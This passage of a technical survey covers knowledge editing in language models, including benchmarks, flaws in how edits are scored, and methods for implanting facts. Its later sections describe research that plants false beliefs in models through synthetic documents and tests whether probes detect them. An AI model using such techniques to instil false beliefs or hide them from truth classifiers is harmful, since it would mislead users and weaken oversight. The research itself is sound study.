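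Models did worse when they had to revise their beliefs repeatedly. Under one rule for repeated revision, roughly, if a later report contradicts an earlier one, the result should be the same as if only the later report had arrived. Someone who hears that the tower is in Paris, and then that it is in London, should end up with the same beliefs as someone who heard only about London. In *AGM-Bench*, models held on to information that had been withdrawn and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were better at a single revision but deteriorated faster over several. Both date from early 2025, so current models may do better. *DeltaLogic* (2026) describes a similar test, in which one premise of an existing logic problem is changed slightly to check whether the model changes exactly the conclusions it should.

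These problems are easier to score than edits to weights, because the prompt lists the belief base. After an edit to the weights, a tester has no such list and must infer from the model's answers which beliefs it had and how they were connected. The next section describes benchmarks that attempt this with real-world facts.

### The case against editing facts at all

Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, argue that developers shouldn't treat language models as editable stores of facts, mainly because there are too many facts to keep up with. They put the number of notable facts in the world at over 100 million, and ask whether a 0.3% change in a population statistic, a new sports record or a president's daily whereabouts should each count as a fact that needs an edit. Choosing which facts to edit introduces bias. Tests for side effects would also favour popular subjects,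 so damage to obscure facts could go unnoticed.

Their estimate also depends on the choice of unit. It is the number of Wikidata items, which are entities such as the Space Needle. Counting triples would give a much larger number, since most entities have several facts attached to them.

Pinter and Elhadad also argue that some questions have no right answer to insert. Changing a model's answer to "Which government agency faked the moon landing?" would not improve it, because the model should reject the assumption behind the question. Keeping a collection of facts consistent after a change can also be NP-hard in rule-based systems, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. They infer that editing will at best be roughly consistent. But this limit applies to the hardest cases, which do not include working out the country and time zone of a relocated tower.

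They recommend keeping facts in an external store that the model consults, so that an edit is only a change to a database. They concede that a model may still answer from outdated information in its weights, and that editing is useful for studying how models work. Even with an external store, an editor still has to work out what else an edit should change. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) addresses this problem for documents, and separates correcting an article from updating it after the world has changed. It treats belief bases as a better model for documents than belief sets, since no document states everything that follows from it.

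Hase and colleagues reply that editing is necessary despite its problems, because models in use should be able to learn new facts and developers should be able to control particular beliefs. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The argument from quantity is strong against using edits to keep all of a model's knowledge up to date, however good models or editing methods become. It is much weaker when a developer wants to change a few facts and can state in advance which others should change with them. An external store also isn't enough when someone wants information removed, because the information would still be in the weights.

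## Measuring what else an edit changed

The standard scores leave out the facts closest to an edit, such as the Space Needle's country and height after an edit that places it in Paris. Two benchmarks from 2023, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, test some of these facts. Both take their correct answers from Wikidata triples rather than from an analysis of what a rational reasoner would conclude.

### Six tests around one triple

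Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits to measure ripple effects, the changes in other facts that follow from changing one. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. RippleEdits then tests the edited model with six kinds of question.

| Test | What it covers | Right answer after the edit |
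|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow by a rule | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Composition through the new answer | The edit combined with a fact about Carminowe | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Composition through the subject | The edit combined with a fact that leads to Prince | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
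| Subject aliasing | Other names for Prince | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Other answers to the same question | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about Prince | Prince's mother is the same |

The benchmark has 4,000 edits. Half are facts that had recently changed in Wikidata, so older models wouldn't know them. The other half are false statements, such as London being the capital of France, split equally between random subjects and subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. For each of 54 relations, Cohen and colleagues listed the relations that depend on it and wrote a sentence template and rules for working out the new answers. A program applied these to triples within two steps of the edit, which gave about 19 to 27 questions per edit. In a manual check of 200 questions, all paired the right types of entity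 and 98.5% were grammatical. The check did not cover whether each answer follows from its edit.

It is sometimes unclear which facts an edit should change. Under one of the rules, siblings have the same mother, so Prince should now have the same mother as Carminowe. Yet in the example for relation specificity, Prince's mother should stay the same. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar case. If an edit makes two people siblings, either one's father could change to match the other's, depending on who adopted whom. Either update is valid, but they can't both be true, so whoever writes the answer key has to choose one.

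Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a separate network to turn ordinary training steps into local edits. They compared these methods with putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. The three weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. Prompting scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA.

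Scores differed greatly between tests. Models answered at least 86.8% of alias questions correctly in every setting. On logical generalisation, GPT-J scored 53.8% after ROME edits to random subjects but 5.5% after edits to popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on an edit to a popular subject.

In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, the model declined to answer in 45%, wrote something wrong or irrelevant in 34.5%, and gave its original answer in only 20.5%. An edit can therefore disrupt a related fact without updating it.

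These results are from models released between 2019 and 2023, but a newer model has the same problem. When Dong and colleagues edited Llama 3 with MEMIT, the model learned 99.8% of the edits but scored only 18.6% on logical generalisation and 34.3% on the two composition tests combined. It scored 75.7% on aliases, so the high alias scores from 2023 don't hold for every model and method.

### Questions that chain several facts

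*MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests the consequences of edits with questions that require two to four facts in sequence. One question is in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and works for Pixar, which is based there. Two edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing, so the answer becomes Beijing.

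The benchmark includes only chains in which GPT-J could recall each unedited fact separately. ChatGPT wrote three versions of every question, and a question counts as correct if the model answers at least one version correctly. The table shows GPT-J's results with only one question's edits applied at a time.

| Editing method | Edited facts recalled | Chained questions | Chained questions, with steps written out |
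|---|---|---|---|
| None (scored on the original answers) | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The unedited model could recall every fact in the original chains but could combine them only 40.5% of the time. Editing therefore lowered this rate from about 40% to 7%.

Zhong and colleagues also proposed MeLLo, which keeps the edits in an external memory. The model breaks a question into smaller ones, drafts an answer to each, and replaces the draft if the most relevant stored edit contradicts it. With GPT-3.5, MeLLo answered 52.1% of questions correctly when the memory held the edits for one question, and 30.9% when it held the edits for 3,000. On a separate set of real changes, such as new heads of government, it scored 91.1% with one question's edits and 85.5% with all of them. In *DeepEdit*, Wang, Chen and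 colleagues (2024) used MEMIT to edit a Llama 2 model. With the edits for 100 questions all in place, the model answered only 7.9% correctly.

One reason for the failures is that a model must use its earlier layers to identify the intermediate entity in a chain, so that later layers can look up the next fact. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects ROME, which puts the new fact in a single layer. They edited one fact in each of 599 two-step questions and asked GPT-J to answer without writing out the steps.

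| Layer edited | Correct when the edit is the first step | Correct when the edit is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |

Suppose a model is asked which country the Space Needle is in. An edit that places the tower in Paris changes the first step, finding the city, so it has to take effect in an early layer. An edit that places Paris in Spain changes the second step, and the model can use it only after it has identified Paris. A developer can't know in advance which step a fact will be used for in later questions, so no single layer is the right one to edit for every question.

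He and colleagues also found that the key ROME computes for a subject depends more on the prompt's wording in deeper layers. The average similarity between the keys for the original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. Edited models also tended to stop at the intermediate answer, for example by answering "Paris" when asked for the country. After edits at layer 5, this tendency blocked 29.8% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct, compared with 3.2% in the unedited model.

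They tried to fix this by writing the same fact into several layers. With six layers, average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, but specificity on CounterFact fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the text became much more repetitive. The gain came entirely from questions in which the edit was the second step, where accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. The edited answer is also the final answer in those questions, so a model that gave it too readily would score well without following the chain. The drop in specificity suggests that this explains at least some of the gain.

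### When edits for one question spoil another

Each MQuAKE question comes with its own edits, and its labelled answer is based on those edits alone. Researchers often apply the edits for many questions together, because a deployed model would have to hold many updates. The edits for one question can then change the right answer to another.

Suppose one benchmark item edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, then tests whether the model says the Space Needle is in France. Another item, written independently, edits the model to place Paris in Spain. If both edits are applied, a model that reasons correctly will answer "Spain", and the benchmark will score that answer as wrong.

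Wang and colleagues found that such conflicts affected 998 items in the 3,000-question subset that most studies used. With all the edits applied together, a perfect editing method could therefore score at most 2,002 out of 3,000, or 66.7%. It would also score lower than a method that ignored the conflicting edits, so the conflicts could reverse the ranking of methods as well as lower their scores.

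Wang and colleagues removed the affected items to create MQuAKE-2002. This made little difference for a weak method. With all the edits applied using MEND, Llama 2 scored 3.9% on the original subset and 4.1% on the cleaned one. The errors matter more for methods that follow most of the edits, such as those with an external memory.

Zhong and colleagues replaced their subset in September 2024, after a reader reported the problem. In the new version, each pair of subject and relation has at most one answer once all the edits are in force. Since both versions have 3,000 questions, a score is hard to interpret unless the study states which version it used and how many edits were in force.

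### Scoring only the edits that worked

Researchers can measure the consequences of every edit they attempted, or only of those that passed a first check. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits after which the model gave the new answer to the direct question. They also kept a test question only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit.

Both filters exclude uninformative cases. A failed edit can't show how knowledge spreads, and a wrong answer about the Space Needle's height isn't evidence of damage if the model didn't know the height before the edit.

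But the filters leave each model and method with a different test. Of the 2,000 edits based on recent changes, an average of 853 remained for GPT-2, along with 29% of the test questions. For GPT-3, 822 edits and 55% of the questions remained. For the edits to popular subjects, 71% of the questions remained for GPT-2 and 94% for GPT-3. A difference between their scores could therefore be due to the questions as well as the models.

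Filtering on success can also reverse the ranking of two methods. The following example is invented, with one consequence to test per edit.

| | Edits attempted | Edits that worked | Consequences also right | Score on edits that worked | Score on all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 100 | 90 | 45 | 50% | 45% |
| Method B | 100 | 30 | 20 | 67% | 20% |

Method B has the better filtered score, perhaps because it worked only on the easy edits, but a developer who needs 100 facts changed would do better with method A. The two scores are related by

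$$P(\text{edit and consequence right}) = P(\text{edit right}) \times P(\text{consequence right} \mid \text{edit right})$$

The filtered score is only the last term, so it should appear alongside the success rate.

Filtering can also leave very few cases. RippleEdits started with about one preservation question for every two edits, before Cohen and colleagues removed those the model couldn't answer. With MEMIT on GPT-2, the preservation score was 100% for recent and popular edits but 20% for random ones. This gap may be due more to the small number of questions than to any real difference. With 20 questions, a method whose true success rate is 50% will often score between 30% and 70%.

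Huang and colleagues developed a joint editing method in 2026 that can reject an edit as too risky, and they count the rejected edits in every score. They also tested two rival methods with the same rejection rule, so that all three attempted the same share of edits. This prevents a method from looking better because it skips hard cases.

Dong and colleagues addressed a different problem, which is that a RippleEdits question may depend on a fact that is in Wikidata but not in the model. For example, after an edit to which university someone attended, the model may be asked which city that university is in. A model that is wrong about the university's location will fail even if it reasons correctly. When they removed such questions, Llama 3's score on logical generalisation after ordinary edits rose only from 19.3% to 19.5%, so missing background facts don't explain the low score.

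Putting the background fact in the prompt raised the score for logical generalisation to 33.1% and the score for composition from 33.2% to 68.4%. The gain in composition is hard to interpret because the added fact can contain the answer. If the edit makes Carminowe Prince's sibling, the question asks for the sibling's profession, and the prompt states Carminowe's profession, the model may only need to copy it.

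### Neighbours in a graph and neighbours in a model

Both benchmarks look for an edit's consequences among its neighbours in a knowledge graph, meaning the facts that a few triples link to it. The most extensive benchmark of this kind is *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which has 311,000 entries in 25 subject areas. It divides its tests by whether a chain of triples contains the whole edited triple. If it does, the answer should reflect the edit. If the chain contains only part of the triple, or none of it, the answer should stay the same.

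The rule makes it possible to generate combined tests automatically, such as a multi-step reversed question that uses another name for the subject. But its results depend on how the graph records a fact. The question "What is the time zone of the city where the Space Needle stands?" contains the edited triple, so its answer should change. If Wikidata also had the triple (Space Needle, time zone, Pacific Time), that triple would share only the subject with the edit, and the rule alone would treat Pacific Time as an answer to preserve. The lists of dependent relations in RippleEdits can avoid this error, but only for the relations they include.

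An edit can also affect facts that are far away in the graph. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that RippleEdits doesn't check whether changing the capital of France alters a model's answer about the population of Poland. Researchers have looked for such effects by comparing a model's internal representations of different facts.

An earlier measure, GradSim, introduced by Qin and colleagues in 2024, compares the gradients of two facts. A fact's gradient is the direction in which a training step on that fact would move the model's weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, changing one fact is likely to affect the other. Computing gradients takes a lot of processing, and each one is as large as the model itself, about 32 gigabytes for Llama 3.

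Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, replaced the gradient with a single vector of about 16 kilobytes. Their measure, CLaRE, uses *h*, the model's running vector at the subject's last token, in the last of the layers that causal tracing identifies as important. For facts *i* and *j*, the score is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{CLaRE}(i,j) = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i \rVert\, \lVert h_j \rVert}$$

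A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Baser and colleagues edited three models with five methods and measured how much the output changed for 1,000 pairs of one edited and one unedited fact. The rank correlation between CLaRE and the size of the change was 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim.

These correlations may be higher than those in everyday use. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of effects, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would. For Llama 3, the main results in their paper give correlations of 0.80 to 0.88, but a second analysis, which they describe as using the same pairs, gives 0.62 to 0.71.

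The two kinds of neighbourhood were quite different. Baser and colleagues linked two facts in GPT-J when their CLaRE score was above 0.7. Kate Winslet's British citizenship was linked to 1,257 of the 11,427 facts in their collection. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links connected facts about different subjects. A test limited to two steps in a knowledge graph would miss many of these links.

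CLaRE predicts how much an answer will change, but not whether it should change. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, a large change in the model's answer about which country it is in could be correct, while an equally large change in its answer about the tower's height would be damage. A developer therefore needs a fact's neighbours in the graph to work out which answers should change, and its neighbours in the model's representations to find which others are at risk. Removing knowledge raises a similar issue, which researchers usually study in terms of how close other topics are to the removed one.

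Huang and colleagues found that, among facts that should have stayed the same, GPT-J lost more of those whose keys were close to the edited key. Among facts that should have changed, edits were most successful when the keys were moderately close. Success fell when the keys were very close but the facts needed different new answers, as it did when MEMIT changed many facts about John Smith at once.

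### Editing the consequences as well

If an edit doesn't also change the facts that follow from it, a developer can work out those facts first and edit them too, as *ChainEdit* does. To find rules for deriving these facts, Dong and colleagues took pairs of entities connected by a relation in Wikidata and looked for other paths that often connect the same pairs. For example, a person's nationality is often the country of their birthplace. This produced 3,120 candidate rules. A language model rated how generally each rule holds, and the researchers kept those rated true or usually true.

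For each edit, the program finds the rules that apply. In one example, the edit makes Carol the father of Alice. One rule is that a person's mother is the father's spouse, so the program queries the model for the name of Carol's spouse. If the model outputs "Mary", the program changes Alice's father to Carol and her mother to Mary together. For the Space Needle, a similar rule could add the edit (Space Needle, country, France).

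Huang and colleagues also build a list of neighbouring facts, but they plan the changes together. As in ROME, each fact *i* has a key *k*ᵢ, and the method searches for a value *v*ᵢ that would produce the new answer. The search minimises

$$\sum_i -\log P(\text{new answer}_i \mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_i (1+d_i)\,\lVert v_i - Wk_i\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2$$

The unweighted term favours values that produce the new answers. The α term penalises large changes to the layer's output *Wk*ᵢ, especially when *d*ᵢ is high, which means the key is close to the key of a fact that should be preserved. The β term keeps the values of two edited facts close together if their keys are close, since *s*ᵢⱼ rises as the distance between the keys falls. A final check rejects the edit if the planned values would not produce the new answers, which happened for 3.7% of edits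 in the main test.

The table shows both studies' results on the RippleEdits questions about popular subjects. All are for Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters.

| Method and study | The edit itself | Logical generalisation | Composition | Aliases | Other relations | Other answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT alone (Dong and colleagues) | 99.8% | 18.6% | 34.3% | 75.7% | 38.0% | 31.2% |
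| MEMIT with rules (Dong and colleagues) | 90.0% | 58.7% | 37.4% | 65.8% | 41.9% | 37.0% |
| MEMIT with neighbouring facts (Huang and colleagues) | 95.2% | 58.3% | 38.9% | 61.1% | 43.5% | 37.6% |
| AlphaEdit with neighbouring facts (Huang and colleagues) | 99.2% | 60.5% | 43.2% | 62.6% | 55.7% | 41.4% |
| Joint editing (Huang and colleagues) | 96.2% | 72.1% | 58.2% | 73.3% | 72.4% | 63.8% |

MEMIT's score on logical generalisation is 18.6% in one study and 58.3% in the other. The scores probably differ because Huang and colleagues gave every method the neighbouring facts to edit, which makes their MEMIT result comparable to MEMIT with rules. Among other differences, Dong and colleagues undid each edit before making the next, while Huang and colleagues let edits accumulate.

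The edits added by the rules made MEMIT less reliable on the original edit, because they often share its subject and conflict with it. MEMIT-Merge, which reduces this conflict, restored the success rate to 98.2%.

Joint editing protected other facts much better than the alternatives, and a further experiment suggests why. The score on other relations fell from 72.4% to 56.1% without the α term, and logical generalisation fell from 72.1% to 61.2% without the β term. The method also scored better than the alternatives on most measures of spread and preservation when it had to make every edit, so skipping hard edits doesn't explain its advantage.

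However, once a developer edits the consequences directly, logical generalisation no longer tests whether the model can infer them. If the program has inserted France as the tower's country, a correct answer shows that the rule list included the country and that the extra edit worked, not that the model inferred the country from Paris. Dong and colleagues searched for rules about the relations that RippleEdits tests, so their list may fit the benchmark better than it would fit a developer's own edits. With MEMIT, the rules raised composition by only 3 points, compared with 40 for logical generalisation.

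Longer rule lists would cover more consequences, but Dong and colleagues warn that the number of edits could then grow exponentially. To test whether a model can use a new fact, a developer should therefore leave some consequences out of the edits and test only those.

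## Telling a learned fact from a learned phrase

Sometimes an edit doesn't spread to other facts because the model has learned a phrase rather than a fact. For example, it may have learned only to produce "Paris" after "Space Needle". The standard scores can count this as a success because they test for particular words in conditions that make those words easy to produce.

### Giving the model part of the answer

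Suppose an edit moves the Space Needle to San Diego, and each word of the answer is one token. The obvious test is to ask for the city and read what the model writes. Editing studies have mostly used teacher forcing instead, which scores the answer one word at a time and always supplies the correct earlier words. The tester first checks whether the model's top prediction after the question is "San". Whatever the prediction was, the tester then adds "San" to the text and checks whether the next prediction is "Diego". If *q* is the question and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the words of the right answer, the score is

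$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_{w} P(w \mid q, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) = y_t\Big]$$

A model that would have answered "Seattle" gets the first word wrong but may get the second right when given "San", because "Diego" often follows it. It then scores 50% without being able to name the city. The test also ends at the last word of the right answer, so a model that would have written "San Diego, in downtown Seattle" scores 100%.

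Models are normally given the correct earlier words during training, but nobody can supply them when a user asks a question. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) reviewed the original tests of 12 editing methods and counted only one method whose developers had let the model write freely.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much the success rate of edits depends on the scoring method. They took questions from three public question-answering datasets and used six methods to correct three models' wrong answers, one edit at a time. With the usual scoring, 95.6% of the edits succeeded on average. When the models wrote freely and another language model graded the answers, the average was 38.9%. Scores also fell sharply on the standard benchmarks CounterFact and zsRE, so harder questions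 can't be the main explanation.

Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 on 3,000 of their questions, changing one part of the scoring at a time to find the cause. The table lists the results from the usual test to the most realistic one. GRACE stores edits in a lookup table outside the weights, and WISE sends some questions through an edited copy of part of the model.

| Test | Fine-tuning one layer | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
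|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester supplies the correct earlier words | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Model writes freely, but tester cuts the answer to the right length | 100.0% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 99.6% | 76.5% |
| Same, with a second model as grader | 100.0% | 95.4% | 88.6% | 99.2% | 70.0% |
| Model writes until it stops, with a second model as grader | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% | 30.1% | 4.6% |
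| Same, with task instructions before the question | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

Cutting the answer short made more difference than supplying the correct words. Most of the losses appeared once the models could continue past the right answer. In one case, the model correctly named the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then repeated the name over and over. In another, it gave the expected "April 1st" but added that this day ends at noon on April 2nd.

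A false continuation is evidence that the model hasn't learned the fact, but repetition mainly shows that the edit damaged its ability to stop. The 20.2% for fine-tuning therefore probably understates how many answers the model learned, although few developers would want to release a model that repeats itself.

The models did much worse with many edits. After 1,000 edits made one after another, the average success rate in free writing was about 9%.

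### Asking for the opposite

A model that has learned where the Space Needle is should respond differently to "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle is not in". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this by adding "not" to the edits, the test prompts or both. They applied nine locate-and-edit methods to two models, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. The table shows how often Llama 3 produced the edited answer on two of the datasets, and each range covers all nine methods. The prompts in the table use the Space Needle in place of the paper's own examples.

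| Sentence used for the edit | Test prompt | Is "Paris" right? | Multi-CounterFact | Wiki-CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle is in Paris | The Space Needle is in | Yes | 96–98% | 65–78% |
| The Space Needle is in Paris | The Space Needle is not in | No | 67–77% | 4–8% |
| The Space Needle is not in Paris | The Space Needle is not in | Yes | 96–98% | 59–74% |
| The Space Needle is not in Paris | The Space Needle is in | No | 76–86% | 34–56% |

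On Multi-CounterFact, "not" made only a modest difference. After an edit that denied an answer, the models still usually gave that answer to the plain question. Results on zsRE were even worse, and the models gave the edited answer to 83% to 89% of the negated prompts. Liu and colleagues conclude that every method collapses on every dataset, but this is too strong, because the methods mostly passed the negated prompts on Wiki-CounterFact.

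They suspect that the edits connect the subject directly to the new answer and largely bypass the words in between. This is plausible because these methods make their change at the subject's last token, before the model processes the "not". Later layers would have to combine the change with the "not", and the usual editing objective doesn't train them to do that.

A tester should also give the negated prompts to the unedited model. If it completes "The Space Needle is not in" with "Seattle", it was mishandling "not" before the edit.

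Liu and colleagues also tested whether an edited model could classify the edited statements as true or false. After MEMIT edits, a Qwen2.5 model produced the new answer for 93.4% of the Multi-CounterFact edits but classified only 37.3% of the statements correctly. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model seems to have kept labeling as false many of the statements it had learned to complete.

### Limits of weight edits and a simpler alternative

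Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation for the damage that weight edits cause. Suppose a researcher records a layer's output vectors for *n* inputs. The vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. In direction *k*, their typical size is σₖ/√*n*, where σₖ is a number called a singular value. If an edit shifts the output by *c*ₖ in that direction, the shift relative to the normal signal is

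$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

In layer 10 of a Llama 3.1 model, the largest singular value was about 40 million times the smallest. A shift too small to matter in a strong direction can therefore be far larger than the normal signal in a weak one. If successive edits push the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits.

The argument assumes that each edit is small and that the directions stay roughly fixed, but Ren and colleagues found that the weak ones drift quickly over repeated edits. It also doesn't show that the model uses the weak directions for anything. Greater distortion was strongly correlated with lower success for ROME (a rank correlation of −0.86), but only weakly for AlphaEdit (−0.20). Some of the correlation for ROME may arise because distortion and damage both increase with the number of edits. Ren and colleagues call their theory a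 falsifiable hypothesis. It offers a possible reason why many edits break a model, but it doesn't prove that weight editing must fail.

Ren and colleagues compared weight edits with a simpler method, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), and their results are stronger evidence against using weight edits for routine updates. SCR, which He and colleagues had proposed, stores new facts as text, looks up the relevant ones and adds them to the prompt. Ren and colleagues applied a series of edits to a DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning. SCR gave the new answer in 90% of cases, AlphaEdit in 46% and ROME in 1%. On questions that required using the new fact, SCR scored 45.3% and AlphaEdit 7.6%. However, SCR makes each answer slower.

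### Reasoning that overrules an edit

After some of the weight edits, the DeepSeek model produced the right next word but then returned to the old fact in its written reasoning later in the same response.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRANE*, studied the same problem in models that take images as well as text. In one example, an edit is meant to make the model identify a photograph of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico, as Brasenose College, Oxford. With teacher forcing, the model scores almost perfectly, because it can't write any reasoning during the test. When it writes freely, it identifies the UNAM library, notes the conflict and rejects the edit.

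To detect such cases, Huang and colleagues count an edit as a "Grounded Success" only if the answer matches the edit and the written reasoning bases the answer on the edited fact. They compared this score with the teacher-forcing score for six editing methods. The two scores differed by 5.5 to 99 percentage points in Vision-R1, which writes out its reasoning, and by less than 23 points in LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't.

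The clearest rejections came with IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt. Vision-R1's Grounded Success with IKE was 57.2% when the photograph was compatible with the edit, but 10.8% when it contradicted the edit. This conflict is unusually direct because the evidence against the edit is in the model's input. An edit to the Space Needle's location in a text-only model would conflict only with what the model had already learned.

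Other methods failed for different reasons. Fine-tuning, LoRA and WISE destroyed Vision-R1's reasoning format, so none of its outputs were valid. In another model, GRACE succeeded on 91.2% of the original questions but only 0.2% of the reworded ones, because its lookup table matched little beyond the exact query.

Huang and colleagues' own method, also called CRANE, retrieves stored facts and trains the model to follow them even when they contradict an image. The method reached 96.9% on the conflicting cases. Its training examples teach the model to cite the edited fact in its reasoning, and Grounded Success partly measures whether the model does this. The score is therefore better evidence that the model follows supplied facts than that it treats them as true.

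### Reciting a passage without knowing its facts

Teacher forcing can also hide a failure during training. A developer who edits a model with a passage instead of a triple usually trains it to predict each word from the correct words before it. Suppose a passage says that the Space Needle moved to Paris, describes its new site beside the Seine and ends by saying that it is now in France. The earlier sentences make "France" easy to predict, so the training loss on that word is small and the model learns little from it.

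In *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern before making any edits. The loss fell towards the end of each passage even though the later facts were also new to the model. It fell in the same way when they shuffled the sentences, so easier sentences at the end don't explain the drop.

The edited models could often recite a passage but not answer questions about it. In one comparison, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with LoRA. The model reproduced essentially the whole passage when they repeated the question used for the edit, but only 43.8% of its answers to questions about single facts contained the full key phrase. Recall was generally worse for facts later in the passage.

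Their remedy makes the earlier sentences a less reliable clue during training. Models track word order by attaching position information to each token. For each sentence the model has to learn, the remedy randomly shifts the positions of the text before it, then restores the normal positions after training. In the LoRA example, this raised the share of answers with the key phrase from 43.8% to 56.8%. A broader measure of overlap with the right answers improved in all 30 combinations of method, model and dataset, by 4.4 points on average.

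Training here uses whole passages, but the target is every fact in them. A tester who scores only whether the model can recite a passage would miss this difference.

### Training on documents from a world where the fact holds

Synthetic document fine-tuning uses a much larger training unit. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook pages and other documents that take the new fact for granted, and the developer trains the target model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared how deeply this method, the most persuasive of 20 prompts, and AlphaEdit each implant a fact.

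They started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. This can settle questions that a triple leaves open. For the Space Needle, it could say when the tower moved, why, and whether it is still 605 feet tall. From each description they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result, usually one fact at a time. The 24 facts, all false, fell into four groups:

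- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing to join the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- flagrant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

Slocum and colleagues call their target "belief depth" and divide it into three parts. The first is generality, or whether the model uses the fact in related tasks. If a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they might ask it to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models taught through prompting or synthetic documents did well on such tasks, except when the fact was flagrantly wrong, while models edited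 with AlphaEdit did poorly.

The second part tests robustness. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text containing the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted facts often failed these tests. Facts from synthetic documents mostly passed, though flagrant errors again did worse. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a separate test on a reasoning model, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made little difference.

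The third part is internal representation. Simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones usually marked both prompted and document-trained facts as true. In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained classifiers to pick out the false ones. These classifiers detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the document-trained facts about later events and three of the five about earlier ones. Detection doesn't prove that the model represents a fact as false, because the classifier may pick up a quirk of the training text. For example, the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

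The probability the model already assigned to a false answer was a good predictor of whether it would learn that answer as fact. By this reasoning, it should be easier to teach a model that the Space Needle recently moved to Paris than that it was always there.

The variety of the training documents also mattered. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts had generated them. At one extreme, the model trained only on paraphrases of the original description. It answered direct questions about as well as it did when trained on varied documents, but did much worse on tasks that required using the fact. A model trained on thousands of rewordings can therefore still learn something closer to a phrase than a fact, and direct questions won't reveal this.

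The comparison with AlphaEdit is imperfect. Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into many single-sentence edits, and many of these probably shared a subject, which causes conflicts in methods like AlphaEdit. The descriptions also included some implications of each fact, so the model may have read the answers to some generality questions during training.

Training on so many documents about one fact also made models sometimes mention it in answers to barely related questions. Adding web pages to the training data reduced this, as did starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model wasn't trained to predict.

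### Training a model to accept facts in its prompt

Synthetic documents require a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by training one model to accept any fact in a marked part of its prompt. Each training example contained a fact in the marked part, followed by a document that assumed it. They then inserted false facts that the model had never seen.

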